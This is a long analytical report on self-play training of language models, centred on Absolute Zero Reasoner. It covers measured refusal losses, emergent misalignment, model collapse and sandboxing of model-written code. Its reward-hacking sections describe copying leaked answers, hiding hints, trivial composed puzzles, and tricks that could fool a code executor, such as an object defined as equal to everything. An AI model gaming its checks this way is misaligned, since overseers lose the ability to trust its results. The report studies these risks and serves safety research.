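This broader worry lasted through the year. In November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, saw recursive self-improvement, in which systems improve their own development processes, as a critical path to human-level AI. Tang warned that such systems would create new risks for human oversight.

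### Where the warnings came from

| Warning | Who raised it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote about outsmarting humans | *Quick Cyber Thoughts*, Geeky Gadgets | The AZR paper: one printed passage from one Llama model |
| Self-improving systems need oversight | Geeky Gadgets | The AZR paper's discussion of its limitations |
| Written reasoning may mislead | *Quick Cyber Thoughts* | Anthropic's research on other models |
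| Models may decline when they learn from their own output | Hills, Slashdot commenters | Mostly research on other kinds of training |
| Companies may automate AI research out of public view | Axios | A report on AI companies |
| Self-training amplifies bias | Hills | No evidence given |
| AZR is just overfitting | A Slashdot commenter | An error: the gains carried over from code to maths |
| RLVR models in general risk collapse because they write their own problems | Hills | An error: most RLVR uses problems that people supply |

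The passage about outsmarting humans is weak evidence of danger, even though it comes straight from the paper. Warnings about collapse came mostly from other sources, but Zhao and colleagues had seen a hint of it. In a note on ideas they abandoned, they mention "potential collapse" when they favoured recent puzzles as examples for the proposer. That experiment gave critics a better reason to worry about collapse than the image of a snake eating its tail.

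## Does self-play training make models less safe when it is measured?

AZR models become less safe on standard tests of whether a model goes along with harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four of the released Qwen models with their base models, and all four scored lower after training. The losses were moderate on general tests and severe on a test of malicious code. It is harder to say whether self-play caused them. The lower scores also don't show the hostile aim that some readers saw in the "uh-oh moment", because a model can become less likely to refuse requests without acquiring any aim.

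### Before and after AZR training

Shao and colleagues gave each model harmful instructions directly, without trying to trick it. Three of their tests, HarmBench (400 instructions), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), covered many kinds of harm. The safe rate is the share of responses that another language model judged safe. The researchers also tested the two coder models on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malware such as ransomware and spyware, and counted refusals.

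| Starting model | HarmBench, safe (%) | HEx-PHI, safe (%) | SALAD-Bench, safe (%) | RedCode-Gen, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

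All twelve safe rates fell, by an average of 7.4 points. The smallest fall, for the plain 7-billion-parameter model on HEx-PHI, is a difference of eight instructions and could be chance. Chance cannot explain the falls of 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, because it has so many instructions. Still, the results come from one finished model of each kind, so they don't show how much safety would vary if Zhao and colleagues repeated the training. They also leave out the Llama model that wrote the worrying passage.

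On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterwards. This is probably because the requests resemble AZR's own exercises, since each describes a Python function for the model to write. During AZR training, the model is never rewarded for refusing, in either of its roles. None of the puzzles involves anything harmful, so the model has no opportunity to learn that it should refuse to write some functions.

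Shao and colleagues ran AZR training themselves on the plain and coder versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, and measured the HarmBench safe rate every ten steps for 200 steps. The rate declined gradually in both versions.

However, a safe rate can count more than refusals. A base model that rambles or misunderstands a harmful instruction may be scored as safe, then lose that score if training makes it better at answering. Some of the fall on the general tests may therefore reflect greater ability. The HEx-PHI safe rate can instead understate harm. Its judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe, including responses with plainly prohibited content. The RedCode-Gen figures are easier to interpret because the judge scored refusals differently from irrelevant or broken code.

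The researchers also used an ordinary chat prompt, and the scores might be different under AZR's own training template.

### Models with more to lose

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests when they turn it into a chat assistant, and AZR's base models had not gone through that stage. The results above could therefore understate the method's effect on a finished assistant.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tested the effect of AZR training on three small assistants: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Before training, these models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps of training and had settled at around 70–75% by step 500. A model whose rate fell by 25 points complied with about 130 more of the requests. Refusal rates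 fell in the same way under EVOL-RL, another method in which models train on problems they generate.

This is the best evidence that a lack of safety training did not create the problem in the Qwen base models. It also suggests that the decline slows. Shao and colleagues stopped their own runs at 200 steps, which may be why they saw only a steady fall.

Liu, Fu and Ho propose a remedy that acts on the model's internal activity. They break this activity into a large number of features and use 1,429 harmful prompts to find those that push the model towards refusing, which make up less than 2% of the total. During self-play, they penalise changes to these features but not to the others. They report that this preserved refusals better than a separate reward for safe answers did, with little loss of ability. They also prove that refusal rates cannot move far if the chosen features barely change.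 This guarantee depends on choosing the right features, and they checked their choice by experiment.

An easier repair is to add some safety training afterwards. Shao and colleagues took the plain 7-billion-parameter model after AZR training and trained it on 1,000 pairs of responses to prefer the safer one in each. Its HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before AZR training. They call this insufficient, but the remaining gap is only five instructions out of 400. For this model, the damage was small and mostly reversible. They did not report trying it on the coder models, which had almost stopped refusing malware requests.

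### Is self-play to blame?

Shao and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which is to train the same base models with the same algorithm on problems written by people. Their before-and-after scores therefore cannot separate the effect of self-play from that of any intensive training on code.

The researchers made two other checks with the 7-billion-parameter coder model. They found nothing harmful in the puzzles and solutions it had generated, so it is unlikely that the model learned from bad examples. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its safe rate fell to 52.25%, much lower than the 63.5% after normal AZR training.

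Shao and colleagues suggest from this that "optimization pressure" may be a main cause. The result doesn't really support blaming the pursuit of reward, since safety got worse when they took the reward away. It does fit earlier research they cite, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. One explanation is that safety training changes a model only superficially, so almost any later training can undo it.

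A broader comparison also found that imitation training was worse for safety than RLVR. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested six models trained with RLVR on human-supplied maths or coding problems, and two trained to imitate worked reasoning. They compared each with its starting model on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. Imitation raised the share of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by about three.

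One of the two imitation models, s1.1-32B, also appears in *Safety Tax* (2025), where its harmful score rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after reasoning training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training in maths or code, some models use their chain of thought to justify answering requests they should refuse. These findings are a reason to check whether any reasoning model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. But the increase in *Safety Tax* came from imitation training, which AZR does not use, so it is a poor guide to how much safety an AZR model would lose.

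Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety, but their reassuring average combines quite different results. The table shows the share of harmful responses to the 1,000 prompts in their largest collection.

| Starting model | RLVR training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, SimpleRL-Zoo | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, CodeR1 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths, by Cho and colleagues | 14.3 | 17.1 |
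| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths, by Cho and colleagues | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, SimpleRL-Zoo | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, by Cho and colleagues | 62.6 | 38.0 |

Harmful responses became more common in four of the six cases. The overall improvement comes from a specialised maths model that already complied with most harmful prompts before training. Three of the four increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the rise of 5.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four times its standard error. RLVR on human problems can therefore weaken safety too, though usually not by much.

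Two of these cases are useful comparisons for AZR. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the models that Shao and colleagues tested. Training on human maths problems made it harmful slightly more often, though the difference could be chance, while AZR training lowered its safe rate on SALAD-Bench by a clear 6.2 points. CodeR1 trained an assistant on human coding problems with almost no change in harmfulness, whereas refusal rates fell by about 25 points in the three assistants that Liu, Fu and Ho put through AZR training. The studies used different prompts, judges and models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AZR training reduces safety more than ordinary RLVR does.

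Even if it does, the self-written puzzles may not be the reason. AZR also leaves out the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. Cho and colleagues make this penalty central to their theory of why RLVR is safe. They show that, for a given prompt, the change in the chance of a safe response is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g / β).

Here g is the chance that a line of response earns the reward, s is the chance that it is safe, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged.

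The formula does not cover AZR, for which β is zero, and it has a limitation even for ordinary RLVR. It treats each prompt separately, so a harmful request that never earns a reward should get the same response after training as before. In a real network, the same parameters process every prompt, so practice on Python puzzles can change how the model responds to a request for malware that was not in its training data. The losses that Shao and colleagues measured must have arisen this way, because the training puzzles contained nothing harmful.

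The penalty may also matter less in practice than in the theory, because Cho and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001 or less in their own training runs. The missing penalty is therefore one plausible cause of AZR's larger losses, along with the narrow range of its puzzles and the many rounds of practice in which refusing is never rewarded.

### Agents that change without training

A model can start refusing less often even when its parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through real software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had found. With these notes in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as a reference raised the rate to 66.9%.

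*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) traces some failures of this kind to harmless experience. A record of successful actions encourages the agent to act even when it should not. For example, lighting a flame may be fine in one household task and dangerous in another.

*SEABench* (2026) is a larger test of agents that adapt without changing their parameters. Self-evolving agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 failures (24%) for agents that had not evolved. The benchmark is designed to find situations in which adaptation leads to trouble, so the gap does not show how often failures would happen in ordinary use.

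These results do not carry over directly to AZR, because a released AZR model does not use its store of past puzzles when answering a user. But they suggest that self-play may not be the only cause of lost refusals. Agents that learn to complete tasks seem prone to the same problem, however they learn.

### Self-play that makes models safer

Self-play can also improve safety if training rewards safe behavior. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. Like AZR's proposer and solver, the two roles share one set of parameters.

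The attacker rewrites a human-supplied prompt, trying to disguise it if it is harmful and to make it look suspicious if it is harmless. The defender responds, and a separate safety model judges the exchange. The defender gains reward for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for the outcome is the reverse. Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything.

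The researchers give a short argument for why this should work. If refusing scores zero and an unsafe response scores below zero, the defender can always score zero by refusing. At an equilibrium, neither role can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the attacker must already be using the prompts that hurt the defender most. Since even those prompts cannot push the defender's score below zero, no prompt can draw an unsafe response. In practice, training does not reach an exact equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge considers a response safe.

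The measured safety gains were still large. The harmful share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses fell from 16.3% to 4.4% on HarmBench's undisguised requests. On a set of disguised harmful requests, it fell from 86.4% to 48.9%, which is still high. The model also answered 96.0% of the harmless questions in one test, up from 94.8%, so the gains did not come simply from refusing more questions of every kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became safer, but its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 24.7 to 21.4.

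This study includes the kind of control missing for AZR. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as a defender only, against a fixed set of attacks, and it gave harmful responses to 50.5% of the disguised requests. With self-play, the figure was 37.2%. The improvement also appeared when judges not used in training scored the responses, so the model had probably not just learned to get good scores from one judge.

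*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a similar contest, in which an outside language model scores each response from 1 to 5 and the attacker gains what the defender loses.

Together with the AZR results, this suggests that what a model is rewarded for matters more than whether it plays against itself. These models become better at refusing even though they practise writing attacks on their own safeguards, a far more hostile task than writing difficult Python puzzles. That counts against the idea that an adversarial role corrupts a model on its own. But this kind of safety training needs human-supplied prompts and a judge that can recognise harm. AZR has neither, and the Python interpreter it uses can't detect that a working program, such as ransomware, is harmful.

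### Lost refusals, greater ability and harmful aims

A model can score lower on safety because it refuses less often, because it has become more capable of doing harm, or both. The two causes can be confused, as with SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by setting itself harder and harder tasks. Shao and colleagues found that its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor also rose, from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more of its tasks will finish more of the unsafe ones too.

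Greater ability was only part of the reason, though. The researchers separately judged whether SEAgent intended to carry out each unsafe task, and the share of tasks where it did rose in most categories of risk. Before training, the agent refused some harmful instructions outright. After training, when a user asked for help inserting a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers, it opened an image editor and started work.

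AZR models likewise became better at programming and less willing to refuse. In these models, the combination adds little to what a malicious user could already do, because they are small and people can strip the refusals out of small open models directly. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used one such stripped version of Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 1.4% of harmful prompts on a test where the ordinary assistant refused 86.4%. It would be a bigger problem if a developer used AZR-style training on a much stronger model and released it without checking its refusals again.

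A model that has lost its refusals may write malware when asked, whereas a model with a harmful aim might sabotage a program or give dangerous advice when the user wanted ordinary help. The best-known way to produce this second kind of behaviour by accident is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger relative of AZR's coder models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice and deception among the results. It also summarises a later explanation, that different kinds of narrow bad training push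 models towards the same internal representation of general misalignment. On this account, models learn to behave badly in general more easily than they learn to behave badly in only one area.

AZR is comparable because it trains some of the same models on code, but the experiment's controls suggest that its training is closer to the harmless cases. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered as well as its content. AZR's proposer writes convoluted functions because it is openly instructed to set hard puzzles, and no user receives a flawed program. The comparison would be closer if AZR models had learned to cheat the code executor, because the training would then be rewarding misbehaviour.

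The safety tests on AZR models can't show whether the models have emergent misalignment, because nearly all the prompts ask for something harmful. Researchers test for emergent misalignment by asking a model harmless questions and checking whether it gives malicious answers. Shao and colleagues did not test the AZR models this way.

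## Can the model cheat the program that checks its answers?

AZR models can engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the reasoning their designers wanted to encourage. Zhao and colleagues found several such shortcuts in their experiments, mostly in the puzzles the models set. Some puzzles gave away their answers, and others added no difficulty. The executor that checks the answers is good at marking them right or wrong, but it cannot measure whether a puzzle was worth setting.

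### Why a program is harder to fool

Developers often train models with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The network makes mistakes, and the model being trained can drift towards responses the network overrates. Zhao and colleagues argue that feedback from a real environment, such as a Python interpreter, helps prevent this.

Later experiments support the argument. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small Qwen model by self-play to predict what programs print. Before training, the model rounded halves incorrectly on 61% of samples, for example by predicting that Python rounds 54.5 to 55. Python gives 54, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. After training with answers from an executor, this mistake and another about dividing negative numbers appeared on 4–19% of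 samples. In one of the two runs, though, the model overcorrected and began to round other halves the wrong way.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of an AZR-style loop without an executor. This version admitted puzzles without checking that they ran properly, and rewarded the solver when its answers agreed with each other. Within about 200 steps, the answers agreed almost perfectly and were nearly all wrong. Accuracy on test puzzles fell from 14% before training to below 1% by the end.

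In these experiments, checking the puzzles mattered more than checking the answers. When Pu and colleagues admitted only puzzles that ran and gave the same output twice, rewarding agreement led to 67% accuracy, close to the 71% from rewarding correct answers. Without that check, accuracy fell below 1% even when the executor marked the answers, because the pool filled with programs with ambiguous output.

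### Gaps in the checks

AZR has a similar admission check, but the version printed in the paper can miss functions whose results change between Python sessions, because the executor calls the function twice in the same session. For example, the order in which Python keeps a set of words depends on a random number it normally generates when it starts. A function that turns a set of three words into a list would pass the check, but the solver would have to guess which of six orders the executor had recorded.

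If the solver guessed each of the six possibilities equally often, it would be right about one time in six. The proposer would then earn about 0.60 on average, close to its maximum of 0.65, for a puzzle from which the solver learns nothing. Holding the random number constant would prevent this, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

The printed check for induction tasks, in which the solver writes a function, has a different weakness. Python lets programmers define new kinds of object and choose what they count as equal to. A solver could write a function that always returns an object defined as equal to everything, and that function would pass every test. The executor could prevent this by accepting only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. Zhao and colleagues do not report that any model used either trick.

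Even with these repairs, the executor would accept a pointless function, a function with a misleading name, or a harmful one that avoided the forbidden modules. It runs a program to get its output but doesn't check whether the program does what it should.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the effect of that difference by training a model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote short task descriptions and programs to carry out the tasks, and the executor ran those programs to produce the answer key. At the start of one run, all 431 answers the researchers could check contained the misreading. Training on such answers never raised the share of correct responses above 3%. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs, the share reached 23–58% after three rounds.

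AZR mostly avoids this problem because it gives its solver either the program itself or examples of what the program does. The problem would be more likely if developers extended AZR to tasks that the model described only in words.

### Answers left in view

Zhao and colleagues noticed that some puzzles contained the answer in a global variable, which is a value defined outside the function. It happened most in tasks where the solver had to find an input. Here is a made-up example:

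```python
word = "cat"

def f(text):
    code = 7
    for letter in text:
        code = (code * 31 + ord(letter)) % 1009
    return code
```

The solver sees this code and the output, 63, and must find an input that produces it. Working backwards takes a fair amount of arithmetic. But the first line, which the function never uses, contains the proposer's own input, so the solver can just answer `"cat"`.

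| Solver's eight attempts | Reward for each answer | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All copy `"cat"` | 1 | 0 |
| Two copy it, six answer wrongly | 1 for a copy, −0.5 for a wrong answer | 0.75 |
| All overlook it and answer wrongly | −0.5 | 0 |

The proposer therefore gets no reward for an obvious leak but a high reward for one that the solver usually overlooks. An obvious leak still scores better than an invalid puzzle, for which the proposer loses a point. If many proposals in a batch are invalid, a score of zero can be above average, and the update will then make obvious leaks more likely. Leaky puzzles also go into the task buffer, where they can serve as examples for later proposals.

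Training reinforces a copied answer as much as one the solver worked out. Suppose half of the solver's answers to this type of task are right and the rest are wrong but properly formatted. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so every right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1, however the solver found it. Some other training methods compare an answer only with other answers to the same puzzle, so a puzzle that the solver always gets right has no effect on training. AZR is more vulnerable to leaks because it compares answers across all puzzles of the same type, so a puzzle that the solver always gets right by copying can still affect training.

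Zhao and colleagues tried removing global variables, but performance on the self-play tasks dropped. They suggest the proposer may have learned less well because it was rewarded for an altered version of what it wrote. They left the variables in, except in the initial puzzles, and argue that a solver may still learn by reasoning towards an answer it can see. They compare this with STaR, a 2022 method in which a model sees the correct answer to a problem it got wrong and writes reasoning that leads to that answer.

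The comparison is only partly convincing. STaR removes the answer from the problem before training the model on the reasoning, so the model has to learn to solve the problem without it. AZR leaves the answer in place and doesn't require any reasoning. The drop in performance is also weak evidence that leaks were useful, because a solver that had been copying leaked answers would do worse on the same tasks once the leaks were removed.

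Still, the solver learned to do more than copy. In *CompassPlay*'s three AZR runs, its accuracy at finding inputs rose from 49.0% to 59.6% on a separate test with no leaked answers. Zhao and colleagues do not say how common leaks were, but anyone with the stored puzzles could estimate this by counting the programs in which a global variable matches the recorded input.

Copying a visible answer is also a mild form of cheating, since the solver's instructions do not forbid it. That makes it less likely to lead to broader misbehaviour than cheating such as tampering with tests.

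### Hints and empty puzzles

The proposer can also help the solver through comments in its code, which Zhao and colleagues chose to keep. They point out that the code is the proposer's only way to communicate with the solver in these tasks. A comment that explains a difficult step may make a puzzle more useful, but the executor treats it the same as a comment that states the result and so removes the need to reason.

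In induction tasks, the proposer's message to the solver is a second way to reveal the program. The prompt forbids the proposer to include the program in the message, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the message when they validate the task. In one of their printed examples, the message gives the whole program in English, telling the solver to sort a list, multiply each element by (n − i) and add up the results.

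The solver's response to this message shows how little reasoning it needed. It made mistakes while working through the examples and wrongly concluded that some of the outputs were incorrect, but it then submitted a correct function that followed the message. The executor would have given that function the full score.

Zhao and colleagues found another shortcut when they tried to make puzzles harder by combining old ones. For about half of the proposals, they chose one to three earlier programs, required the model to use all of them in a new program, and rejected any program that didn't. The new program f was supposed to do something further with the result of an old program g, but the model often returned g(x) unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x).

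This met the requirement without adding difficulty. The shortcut may have been the easiest way for the model to comply, and the researchers do not show that the reward caused it. They gave the idea of combining programs a lower priority because the shortcut defeated its purpose. They suggest that a stricter version could run both functions and penalise the proposer if the results match.

### Could the two roles cooperate?

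The same model proposes and solves the puzzles, so it might in principle learn to set itself puzzles that earn easy rewards. Zhao and colleagues see the two roles as cooperative overall, though their rewards are mildly adversarial, because the proposer earns no reward for an impossible puzzle.

The proposer and solver could increase their combined reward by cooperating. If a share s of the solver's attempts succeed and the rest are wrong but well formatted, the solver earns 1.5s − 0.5 on average. The proposer earns 1 − s, provided that some attempts succeed and some fail. The total is 0.5 + 0.5s, which rises as puzzles get easier. If the solver always gets a puzzle right, the proposer earns nothing, but the total reaches its maximum of 1. A model trying to maximise the total would therefore set itself trivial puzzles.

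AZR's training does not directly reward the proposer and solver for cooperating. Each response gets credit only for its own reward, so a proposal gains nothing when the solver succeeds later. The solver also loses reward if it fails on purpose to help the proposer. To cooperate deliberately, a model would have to understand its training and be willing to give up reward in one role to benefit the other, and there is no evidence that AZR models do this.

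Accidental cooperation between the proposer and the solver is more plausible. Suppose the proposer writes a puzzle too hard to solve by reasoning but includes a hint that the solver finds a quarter of the time. The proposer earns close to its maximum reward, and training makes the solver better at finding hints. The proposer then has to hide them better to keep its reward high. Both roles could keep earning reward while the model mostly practised hiding and finding hints.

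Wei and colleagues say that AZR could be affected by a similar problem, which they call a "tunnel-vision" challenger. A proposer could find one way to make puzzles harder, such as adding digits to a multiplication, and keep using it as the solver improved. They recommend basing puzzles on varied real-world material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. AZR does neither, although its puzzles did become more varied during training, by the measures that Zhao and colleagues tracked. Wei and colleagues also note that even a highly capable model might not find the best way to exploit the game if it didn't understand its own situation.

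### Cheating in other self-play systems

Longer training runs have produced clearer cases of reward hacking. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose and prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and training on them did little to help the solver with the problems the researchers wanted it to solve.

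The researchers largely prevented this by having a copy of the original model score each theorem for relevance and clarity. The scoring still depended partly on people, because the researchers read theorems from a long test run and adjusted the scoring instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

The stronger checks that some researchers propose have the same weakness. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets its specification, and describes this as a "non-exploitable" training signal. The solver may be unable to exploit it, but Lean's checks are equally strict and did not stop the proposer from writing useless theorems.

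Changing the proposer's reward can also create new shortcuts. *CompassPlay* rewards a proposer when training on its theorem would change the solver much as training on an example theorem would. In the Lean experiments, the proposer could see the example, and by iteration 75 it was producing near-copies in 96% of eligible cases. With an ordinary difficulty reward, the figure was below 1%. The researchers reduced the copying by also rewarding novelty.

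A model that writes both code and the tests for it can earn reward more directly, by writing tests so easy that almost any code passes. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls this "permissiveness collapse" and proposes rewarding a test only if it helps to distinguish good code from bad, using a separate measure of correctness. A self-play system in *Code-A1* (2026) hides the code from the model while it writes tests, which guards against trivial ones but makes the tests less able to target specific mistakes. AZR's proposer has less incentive to make tests easy, because it earns no reward when the solver always passes.

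### Running code that a model wrote

Running thousands of programs that nobody has read is risky even if the model has no harmful aim. A faulty program could delete files, use up a machine's memory or run forever. A model could also gain reward by interfering with the code that checks its answers, so the risk grows as models become better at programming.

AZR's main safeguard is its list of 15 forbidden modules and functions. Some entries, such as `random`, are there mainly to keep outputs predictable, while others, such as `subprocess`, limit what a program can do to the computer. The printed list omits `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, even though the researchers name it as a package they restrict.

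Isolation is safer because it limits the damage even from code that nobody anticipated. Developers can run each program on a separate machine or in a restricted environment, without passwords or internet access, and stop it if it uses too much time or memory. Zhao and colleagues built their code executor from parts of an existing one and recommend a hosted service such as E2B for safer execution.

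Isolating a model does not prevent cheating if the answer is inside its environment. Wei and colleagues run their bug-fixing agent in a container, a closed-off software environment, and delete the project's version history so that the agent can't look up the original code. They also restore the original test files before checking a repair, in case the agent has changed them.

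## Would a model that writes its own training tasks collapse?

The AZR models that Zhao and colleagues trained did not collapse in runs of up to 500 steps. Some similar systems have collapsed in longer training, but the best-studied of them grades its own answers, whereas a Python program grades AZR's.

The worry behind the press warnings comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied what happens when each model is trained on the previous model's output, and they called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. Later models produce a narrow range of output that resembles the original data less and less. They showed this in simple statistical models and in language models.

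Collapse is worse than a plateau, in which a model stops improving but keeps its gains. It also differs from a loss of variety in answers, which can occur while the model's score on the first attempt stays the same or even rises.

### Why copies of copies shrink

A model with only two parameters is enough to show the effect. We start with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, and repeat the process with the new distribution.

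The standard fit sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds the expected variance is

σ² (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. A few runs that happen to widen pull up this average, and the median is only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would hold the average steady, but the median would still fall to about 36%.

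The centre of the curve also shifts, because the mean of each set of samples differs slightly from the previous mean. After 100 rounds, its expected squared distance from the original mean is 0.63σ², which equals the expected loss of variance. The curve gets narrower and moves away from the original mean even when every step is done correctly.

### Keeping old data and checking new data

The result changes a great deal if some of the original data stay in the loop.

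| Samples used for each new fit | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 from the latest fit | 37% |
| 100, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming from the original distribution | 95% |
| All earlier samples, plus 100 from the latest fit | 98% |

In the last case, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nk²) in round k. This factor approaches 1 because each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data, and it does so quickly enough that the expected variance never falls below 98% of its starting value.

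An outside check on new samples can keep the curve from drifting too far, but it doesn't stop the curve from narrowing. Suppose a program rejects any value more than three of the original standard deviations from the original mean. The centre of the curve then stays within that range, but the values can be nearly identical and still pass.

A check does more if it also supplies correct answers, because each round can then correct errors that resampling alone would preserve.

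### AZR's protections

Two features of AZR give it some protection against collapse. The first is the executor, which supplies the answers. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, a similar loop without an executor broke down within about 200 steps. The second is the task buffer, which keeps earlier puzzles. Zhao and colleagues draw the proposer's examples uniformly from the whole buffer, so at any point in training, about half the examples come from the first half of the run so far.

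The buffer is still a weaker safeguard than keeping all the data in the bell-curve example, where the data includes samples from the original distribution. The oldest puzzles in AZR's buffer, apart from the one-line identity function, came from the base model. The buffer can therefore preserve some of the base model's variety but can't add to it. It also affects training only through the prompts and the old puzzles that fill incomplete batches, so it can't undo changes to the parameters.

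The buffer may not keep every program, either. The training settings list a maximum of 16,384, which a run with mostly valid proposals could reach well before step 500. If new programs then replaced the oldest ones, the proposer would have access only to fairly recent programs.

The model has no outside source of new kinds of puzzle. The proposer is prompted to vary its puzzles, but it could keep them hard just by writing longer versions of old ones, which is the tunnel vision that Wei and colleagues warned about.

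### What happened over 500 steps

Zhao and colleagues measured the complexity and diversity of the plain 7-billion-parameter model's puzzles in two ways each, and all four measures rose during training. One diversity measure counts the changes needed to turn a new program's syntax tree (a diagram of its structure) into those of the example programs. The other is the share of all answers so far that differ from the new one.

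This is evidence against an early collapse, but neither measure shows whether the kinds of puzzle became more varied. The first could rise just because programs grew, since longer programs usually differ in more places. The second would be high even if the proposer just kept multiplying different pairs of large numbers.

Removing the example puzzles from the prompt lowered the overall average from 46.8 to 43.8. Most of the loss was in maths, where the average fell from 38.4 to 33.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples help by increasing diversity, which is plausible, though these scores do not measure diversity directly.

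Zhao and colleagues noted a more worrying "potential collapse" when they favoured recent puzzles as examples. We would expect this from the bell-curve calculation when a loop neglects its older data. They also tried rewarding the proposer directly for diversity, but it made no significant difference. Perhaps the puzzles were already varied enough, or the reward encouraged only superficial differences.

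On tests that resemble the training puzzles, the smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, levelled off after about 200 steps, while the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters continued to improve. Zhao and colleagues argue that AZR is less likely to overfit than a model trained on a fixed collection, because its puzzles keep changing. That is reasonable as long as the new puzzles differ from the old ones in more than surface details.

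### Fewer ways of answering

AZR reduces variety in one measurable sense. Chae, Alam and Rastogi, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the method on the Qwen coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tracked their entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy fell in both models over about 400 training steps, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse.

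Successful training should produce some of this fall. A deduction puzzle has one correct output, and a model that has learned to find it should be less uncertain. The danger is that the model also stops trying unusual approaches that would have solved other problems.

To look for this, Chae and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

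pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A hypothetical base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in half of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem has risen from 5% to 25%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

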